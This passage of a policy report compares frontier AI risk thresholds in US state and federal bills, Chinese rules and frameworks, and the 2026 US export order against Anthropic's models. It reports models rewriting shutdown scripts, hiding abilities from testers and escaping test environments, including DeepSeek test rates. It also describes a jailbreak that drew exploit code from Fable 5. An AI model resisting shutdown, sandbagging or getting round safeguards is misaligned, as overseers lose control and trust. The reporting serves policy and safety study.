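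A company can tell from its own records whether the state laws cover it, and the fine for breaking them is tiny compared with its revenue. The drawback is that the federal threshold is unclear, yet crossing it can have far more severe consequences. In June 2026 the federal government issued an export directive that applied its own security judgement to models on sale worldwide. A company that cannot predict such a decision cannot design its safeguards to avoid one, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

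The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, made a similar complaint soon after an incident that June involving the model Fable. It argued in a commentary that the government needs to address the security risks of the most advanced models, but in a way that is transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate.

Other countries can copy the 50-person threshold into their own laws, as New York and Illinois did. Where the federal government has not written down a threshold, they would have to trust American judgements or make their own.

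### The attempts to override state law

The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI more consistently than it has proposed a replacement. In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to override them. An executive order cannot preempt, or override, a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

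The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress would bar states from regulating AI development on the ground that it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws that prohibit fraud and protect children and consumers.

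In early June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the overridden laws could include the three frontier laws. The draft would also have given CAISI a statutory basis.

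On 23 July the same two members introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Its preemption clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office states in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the clause is aimed at SB 53, RAISE and SB 315.

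The bill keeps the states' lines of 50 people, $1 billion and 10^26 FLOP, but it changes much of what surrounds them:

- **The harms.** It adds help with a cyber weapon to the list. It also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available, which is a different test, since a model might explain something expertly that any library holds.
- **The companies.** A "large" developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion in that time would be exempt from the heavier state duties but covered by the federal ones.
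- **Incidents.** Any loss of control over a frontier model is reportable, whether or not it injures anyone.
- **Acceptable risk.** A model's safeguards are adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. Verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department would apply this test to "very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.
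- **Emergency orders.** The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

The test of acceptable risk comes much closer to a harm standard than anything in the state laws, because it covers probability as well as severity. But it is unclear whether anyone could apply it. A verifier would have to estimate the chance that a model contributes to a pandemic, which is already hard, and then weigh that chance against the value of better software or faster drug discovery. If the expected benefits are very large, the test could justify a very large risk.

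The bill would also make the emergency power the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A written definition would then limit federal officials' discretion for the first time, but the limit might be weak because officials could still cite some other security ground.

A less noticed provision would let the Commerce Department raise the scope thresholds for compute, revenue and spending by regulation, but not lower them. The EU and Korea can move theirs in either direction without passing a new law. The usual objection to compute thresholds is that developers may learn to build dangerous models with fewer operations. If that happened, American officials would need Congress to lower the compute threshold.

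Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the preemption no longer had an end date and that the bill let developers make the first decision to release a dangerous model. But it credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt a release.

### Where the bills stand after the November elections

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September Congress clearly would not act before the elections, although a few senators were still trying. The senators' draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The FRONTIER Act, now H.R. 9925, was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

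The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so supporters of the FRONTIER Act will probably have to reintroduce it to committees with new leaders.

On 19 November two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but it would leave states free to go further. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The three were still collecting comments and had not published the bill's text.

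Even with a new majority in Congress, the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto power to push Congress towards lighter rules, which the administration favours. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties with Europe, but they do not expect the differences between states to disappear. New York's and Illinois's laws are due to take effect on 1 January.

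### One federal standard or many state ones?

The dispute between the federal government and the states is a smaller version of the debate over whether thresholds should be national or global, and both sides use arguments that recur there.

Supporters of a single national standard point out that a model is the same product in every state. If a model helps someone release a pathogen in Chicago, the outbreak could spread to Indiana. The federal government also has weapons scientists and classified information that state emergency agencies lack. Supporters also object to the present arrangement on democratic grounds, since California's legislators in effect write rules for people in Texas who cannot vote for them.

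The argument about cost is weaker than it sounds, at least for now, because a frontier developer could satisfy most of what the three frontier laws require by publishing one framework, reporting incidents within 72 hours and paying for a yearly audit. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told Congress that states are importing European-style regulation and that the country needs one policy to stay competitive. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) also describe an emerging patchwork in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. That may be right for AI laws in general. For frontier laws, the main worry is that the next ten states will not copy California so closely.

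Opponents of preemption reply that the states agree more than "patchwork" suggests. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* reviewed state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found a growing consensus that could serve as a template for federal law. For frontier models, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes signs of a similar consensus around published safety frameworks, with further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

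States can also experiment. Illinois made yearly audits compulsory, and the FRONTIER Act, introduced less than three weeks after Illinois's governor signed that law, would also require them. A federal ceiling would have prevented Illinois from trying this. It would also make everyone depend on Congress to set the right level and revise it in time, and Congress has not yet passed a first version.

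Whether a federal law should replace state laws depends on what it would contain. A strong law, with testers who can see secret information and a power to stop a release, could be worth the loss of state experiments, but a weak one that removed the state laws would leave people less protected than they are now. The Institute for Law & AI took roughly this position on the June draft. It called the draft the best attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written, and wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

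A federal floor would avoid the worst of these outcomes, though companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules. New York and California have already written a more modest option into their laws. New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, and California's law has a similar provision. A company could then meet its state duty by sending one report to Washington. This form of mutual recognition requires no agreement on the harm standard.

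The comparison between US states and countries has limits. Congress can impose a standard on unwilling states, and federal courts can settle what it means, but no body can do either for sovereign countries. The states' task was also easy in one sense, because they were copying another state's definition of catastrophic risk for the same few, mostly American companies, and none of them had to share secrets or trust a rival's testers.

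## What do Chinese rules treat as an unacceptable AI risk?

China's binding rules for generative AI mainly govern what models tell the public, with political content as the top priority. Chinese standards bodies and laboratories have also written detailed documents on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but these are guidance. The binding rules apply based on whether the public can use a service and whether it could sway opinion, not on how much compute was used to train the model.

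### Filing and testing before release

Seven government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that only do research or use a model internally. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image, promotes separatism or terrorism, or spreads harmful falsehoods.

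Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" needs a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, officials also test the model with their own questions before they accept the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence. Neither the EU nor any American state requires official approval before a company releases a model. However, the Chinese requirement applies to the public service, not to model files that a company posts for download.

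A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out how to do the assessment. It has applied since November 2025 and lists 31 harms in five groups:

- violations of core socialist values, from inciting subversion to obscenity
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as disclosing trade secrets
- infringement of people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice.

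The standard sets numerical pass marks. A company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that avoids every delicate subject would fail.

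These thresholds are firmer than any in the EU or American rules on extreme risk, but they suit a different kind of harm. A pass mark of 90% allows one bad answer in ten, which may be reasonable for insults or medical errors but would be far too lax for nerve agent recipes. Nothing in the list measures how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Under the 2024 version of these requirements, providers were supposed to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help make biological or chemical weapons, but there was no test for these risks.

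The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision. It does not define an unacceptable AI risk, but it gives regulators a legal basis for later rules. The amendments also raised the top fine for the worst network security failures to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

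Enforcement so far has reflected the concern with content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during 2026 because of the requirement to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors.

### How much "security" covers

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the absence of danger to "state power, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity", people's welfare, sustainable development and the state's other major interests. State power here includes the rule of the Communist Party. Under this definition, a chatbot that spreads calls to overthrow the government and a cyberattack on the power grid both threaten national security.

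TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the main official guidance on AI risk, is similarly broad. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared it under the CAC's direction. The framework calls for prompt action on risks to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security and "human survival and development". Its list of risks includes illegal output, poisoned training data, and the use of technological monopolies and export controls by "certain countries" to cut off the supply of chips and software. The US government defends its chip controls as a national security measure, so each government treats the other's conduct as a security risk.

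### TC260's framework and its missing compute figure

TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after earlier versions in 2024 and 2025. It is not law, but in 央视新闻's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview by the state broadcaster, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can measure companies against. Courts may come to use it in a similar way. According to Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, the Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion that makes a provider of generative AI software liable only if it was at fault. A judge deciding what a careful provider would have done could well look at official guidance.

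Version 2.0 put much more emphasis on extreme risks. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), it warned of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". It proposed that developers keep sensitive data on such weapons out of training, and that systems have circuit breakers for extreme situations.

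Version 3.0 goes further on loss of control. It describes models that reportedly rewrote shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The preface also warns about models that improve themselves and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control the speed and direction of progress. A separate section covers agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, and an appendix covers how to manage their risks. Safety researchers in London or San Francisco would be familiar with all of these concerns.

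The framework grades risks by where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the five grades that version 2.0 introduced, from low to extremely serious. The grades resemble a scale of concern for sector regulators to adapt, and they do not set a point at which a developer must stop.

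*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva security policy centre GCSP, puts a TC260 tier for advanced systems near 10^26 FLOP of training compute. This is probably mistaken, because the article cites no passage for it and training compute is not among the three criteria that TC260 names. The error matters because the article bases its proposal for an international reference band of 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP partly on China's supposed agreement.

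### The Shanghai framework and its coloured zones

The voluntary Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is much closer to a Western company's safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, wrote it with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. The first version appeared in July 2025, and the current version is 2.0.

For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark a risk it defines as intolerable. A model below both lines is in the green zone, where its developer can release it and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should add safeguards and restrict access. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or deployment. To place a model in a zone, testers must consider together where it will run, who might cause the harm, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The same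 model could therefore be in one zone behind a company's filters and in another as a free download.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied the laboratory's method to recent Chinese and foreign models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They tested seven areas, including cyberattack, biology and chemistry, manipulation, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the assessment in February 2026. The models in the first round are now far behind the frontier, so that round's result is weak evidence about today's models.

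### Which risks are shared

| Risk | Where it stands in China | EU and US frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | TC260 and Shanghai frameworks (guidance) | EU Code, US state laws |
| Cyberattack | TC260 and Shanghai frameworks (guidance) | EU Code, US state laws |
| Loss of control | TC260 and Shanghai frameworks (guidance) | EU Code, US state laws |
| Large-scale manipulation | Shanghai framework (guidance) | EU Code only |
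| Subversion of state power, harm to the national image | Binding measures and content standard | No equivalent |
| Other countries' export controls | TC260 framework (guidance) | No equivalent |

Chinese and Western documents list nearly all the same physical dangers, though the Chinese documents on these are non-binding guidance. China's binding rules cover political risks that have no Western equivalent. Manipulation falls between the two categories. The EU's Code covers it partly to protect elections and other democratic processes, while a Chinese official would be more likely to worry about a foreign campaign against the Party. Testers in Brussels and Shanghai could use the same experiment to find out whether a model changes people's minds and still disagree about which changes are harmful.

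### What Chinese developers do with the documents

For a long time, Chinese rules treated very little as an unacceptable AI risk, at least in public. None of the twelve developers on METR's December 2025 list of published safety frameworks was Chinese. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a graded review of AI companies, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral, so it is hard to treat weak safety practice as peculiar to China.

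On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek, which publishes the weights of its models (the parameters anyone needs to run them), released a 12-page summary of a risk policy. The policy covers cyberattack, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These are almost exactly the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code, and the policy's title uses the EU's term "systemic risk". The red-line categories come from the Shanghai framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

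In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the best models already available and gives it one of three ratings:

- **L1:** weaker than the strongest downloadable model. DeepSeek can release the weights under its normal procedures.
- **L2:** at least as strong as the best downloadable model but behind the leading closed ones. Release requires a red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without the company's filters, and approval by an ethics committee.
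- **L3:** level with the leading closed models or ahead of them. DeepSeek can release the weights only if it shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red line.

The line between L1 and L2 moves when another developer releases a stronger model, as with the EU Code's security commitments. If a competitor released a model better at cyberattacks than DeepSeek's unreleased one, DeepSeek's model would drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, and the red-line analysis would no longer be compulsory. If several developers adopted such a policy, each release could loosen the rules for the next.

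The policy also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers, and DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the committee has at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams. 刘 doubts that companies will keep promises of this kind when they cost money. No release has yet tested the policy.

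Outsiders do have one detailed assessment of a DeepSeek model, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. DeepSeek commissioned the work but agreed the fee in advance and had no say in the findings. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

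The DeepSeek model did worse on safeguards. When testers adapted their attacks to get around them, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. In shutdown tests, the model rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without external filters and in 12% with them. Concordia advises caution about that result because the model often recognised that it was being tested. The filters' effect matters more for policy, because they run on DeepSeek's servers and people who download the weights don't get them.

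### Real agreement or a shared list?

Some see real agreement in the overlap between governments' concerns. The GCSP article argues that governments in conflict over almost everything else keep identifying the same four dangers, and that many of them want tests before release. Scientists have gone further. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report on AI safety research, has a steering committee that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, who heads Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals, so their signatures do not commit Beijing or anyone else.

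Chinese officials are unlikely to be writing about extreme AI risk only to look responsible abroad. Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the TC260 framework was mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's annual national cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings that followed, and released version 3.0 at the same annual event. Version 1.0 had already led to new Chinese standards before version 2.0 came out.

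The better sceptical argument concerns which parts of the framework become binding. The first standards to follow version 1.0 covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules and do not expect that to change. Version 3.0 still names promoting innovation as the first priority. Testing is also limited. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, conceded that China urgently needs routine professional testing of safety guardrails. In July, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) described a state-led benchmark that responds to concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations.

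The agreement on the list of dangers seems genuine, and DeepSeek's policy suggests the list has begun to influence a company. But the agreement doesn't yet cover how much danger is too much, or include anyone with the power to enforce a limit. That could change fairly quickly, since Chinese regulators tend to turn guidance into standards faster than American ones do. In November, officials announced plans for safety standards and legislation covering development through deployment, but gave no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). If the new rules require testing whether models can help with biological weapons, and block the release of models that fail, China will have a binding threshold for one of the dangers that both it and the West recognize.

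## What happened when the US applied its own security test to models sold worldwide?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The restrictions lasted 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Officials have not published the test that the models failed.

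### The release and the order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets organisations find and fix flaws in important software before attackers do. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said officials had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

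Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on a Friday, in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. The company announced the shutdown the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and kept its older models running.

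If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, Americans would have kept both models. That is odd for a safety measure, because an American criminal could exploit a weak safeguard as easily as a foreign criminal could. The order makes more sense as a rule about who may have a powerful tool, as export controls usually are.

### What officials feared

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should block. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5, and the government had learned of their report.

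Accounts differ widely on how serious this was. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

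David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, described a much more serious weakness that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after it refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

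Outsiders cannot settle this, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic has a stake in the results of its own tests. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the time it had to comply. Politics complicates the question further, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. None of this proves that the security concern was a pretext, but without a published threshold, nobody outside the government can check whether it was.

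The dispute also concerns what the threshold should measure. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between testing whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools and testing whether it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic's defence relies on the first test. If Fable 5 could do only what older models do, blocking it would deny an attacker very little.

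Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second test too easily, because no government can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that the ability is new may mean acting too late. Officials also had reason to be cautious with Fable 5, because only its safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Someone who saw a small gap in those safeguards could reasonably worry about a larger one.

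Anthropic replied that no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. If one narrow bypass were enough for a recall, it argued, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models. That is probably right, so a workable threshold would have to specify how bad a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

### How an export rule came to cover a chatbot

US export controls mostly work through a public list of goods, software and technology that need a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the system, can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter, without public consultation, saying that it needs a licence for a specific export from now on. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export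 Controls Directive"* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received some in 2025.

The order could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company in California shows controlled technical designs to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India, so the company may need a licence to let its staff do their jobs.

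Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second fits badly, because the regulation covers only those countries, while the order required a licence for every foreigner.

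It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user in Paris sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside the export rules as long as no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

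The government could argue that access to a model slowly transfers its technology, because rivals can copy part of the model's ability by training their own model on its replies, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review doubts this would persuade a court, since the deemed-export rule excludes compiled software even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority more plausible. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. But this would justify a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed.

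No court has ruled on any of these points. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once foreign users regained access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The law is therefore as uncertain as before, and a future commerce secretary could try the same thing.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop releases, but it wanted Congress to put that power in a statute, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had an interest in saying so, but two Republican and two Democratic members of the House raised similar concerns. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had judged all models by the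 same standard, and who would decide when to restore access. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would limit emergency orders of this kind.

### How the restrictions ended, and the case of GPT-5.6

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), he allowed a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners were US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained off. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials allowed it back first because they trusted the people who would use it.

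The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also stopped more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. This makes it harder to tell what had changed, apart from the new filter and Anthropic's promises to give officials earlier access to new models, share information about jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for government research.

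Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon technique would probably have scored low on the first criterion. Even with a scale, the two sides could have disagreed about how high a score justifies a recall, but they would have been judging the jailbreak by the same criteria.

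OpenAI's next model went through a similar process without an order. In June two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* described them only as partners whose participation it had shared with the government. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

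OpenAI wrote that it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The request was formally voluntary, like the testing scheme in the executive order of 2 June. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its main product, so it had good reason to agree, and HSF Kramer asks how voluntary such reviews can be after the Anthropic order. Customers outside the United States also had to wait for GPT-5.6, although their own governments had not asked for a delay.

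### Effects abroad

Project Glasswing admitted about 150 new institutions from 15 countries on 2 June. The Korean members, including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix, SK Telecom and the state internet security agency, lost access about ten days later, according to *US export controls on Mythos* (Shin, 2026). They had received credentials but had not yet started using Mythos 5 in earnest, so the immediate damage to Korean cyber defence was small. In Britain, the MP and former armed forces minister Al Carns said that researchers had been studying Anthropic's model and hospitals had been piloting it.

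Business customers were mostly alarmed by how easily it had happened. Marc Warner, the chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, that the idea of an American cut-off was "one that almost nobody took seriously until this weekend". Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers, and few of those in Europe have a comparable local model to switch to. Still, 43% of British organisations in a survey that Birchall cites said that cost and performance outweighed worries about sovereignty.

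Politicians concluded that their countries needed their own AI. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country which depends on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collected reactions from seven French, British and Dutch politicians, from the centre to the far right. They wanted to keep access to the models or to stop needing it, and none asked for a say in how Washington tests them. President Macron used the G7 summit in France that week to look for a way for European "trusted partners" to use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

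Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in early June, but that the two sides still had to agree on terms. The European Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing the model until 10 September, three months after selected partners first had it. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Techzine noted that ENISA still did not have the newer Mythos 5.1.

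The US order can explain only part of the delay, because it lasted 18 days and the terms were unsettled before it began. But on the day it ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on when its international partners could return. The Commission had been able to demand access to models since 2 August, which may have helped, but it has not said whether it did. A regulator cannot apply its own threshold to a model it cannot test, and the EU depended on a foreign company, and for a time on that company's government, for access to Mythos 5.

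### Should one government have this power?

The main argument for letting the host state decide is speed. Officials acted three days after the release, and the models were off within hours. No international body could have done this. The EU's AI Office had no enforcement powers until August, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* explains that the existing international export control groups work by consensus and update their lists slowly. The United States also had the company, its servers and most of the relevant secret information within reach. If Fable 5 had been helping people release a pathogen, an order within days could have saved many lives, both in the United States and abroad.

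On the public evidence, though, the danger in June was much smaller than that. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, which it did after a fairly narrow fix. American officials also cannot control similar abilities in foreign models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable models stayed on sale.

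The argument against letting the US decide alone is that the people who made the decision answered only to Americans. Their legal task was to protect US national security, and nobody in the process represented foreign users such as Korean chipmakers or British hospitals. They relaxed the order first for US organisations, and foreign users could appeal only through an American court. It took three days to stop the models and another 18 to lift the restrictions. If the order was a mistake, everyone else had to wait for the US government to correct it.

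The case showed that the US government can remove a model from the whole world in an evening, and that a developer without nationality checks cannot apply such an order only to foreigners. But eighteen days of one case are not enough to settle which argument is stronger. The order's benefit and harm are unknown, because there is no public report of an attack that used the technique and no estimate of what defenders abroad lost. There was also no global body whose speed or judgement could be compared with the US government's.

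A global threshold might not have prevented the order either, because a government that fears foreign spies can cite national security regardless of what agreements it has signed. Published criteria and a duty to consult allies would have addressed more of the complaints, without requiring every country to adopt the same threshold. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes. If the danger was as small as Anthropic's tests suggest, a few days of consultation would have done very little harm, but with a much more dangerous model, the government would have to order the shutdown first and consult afterward.

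## What do different national thresholds cost a developer that ships one model?

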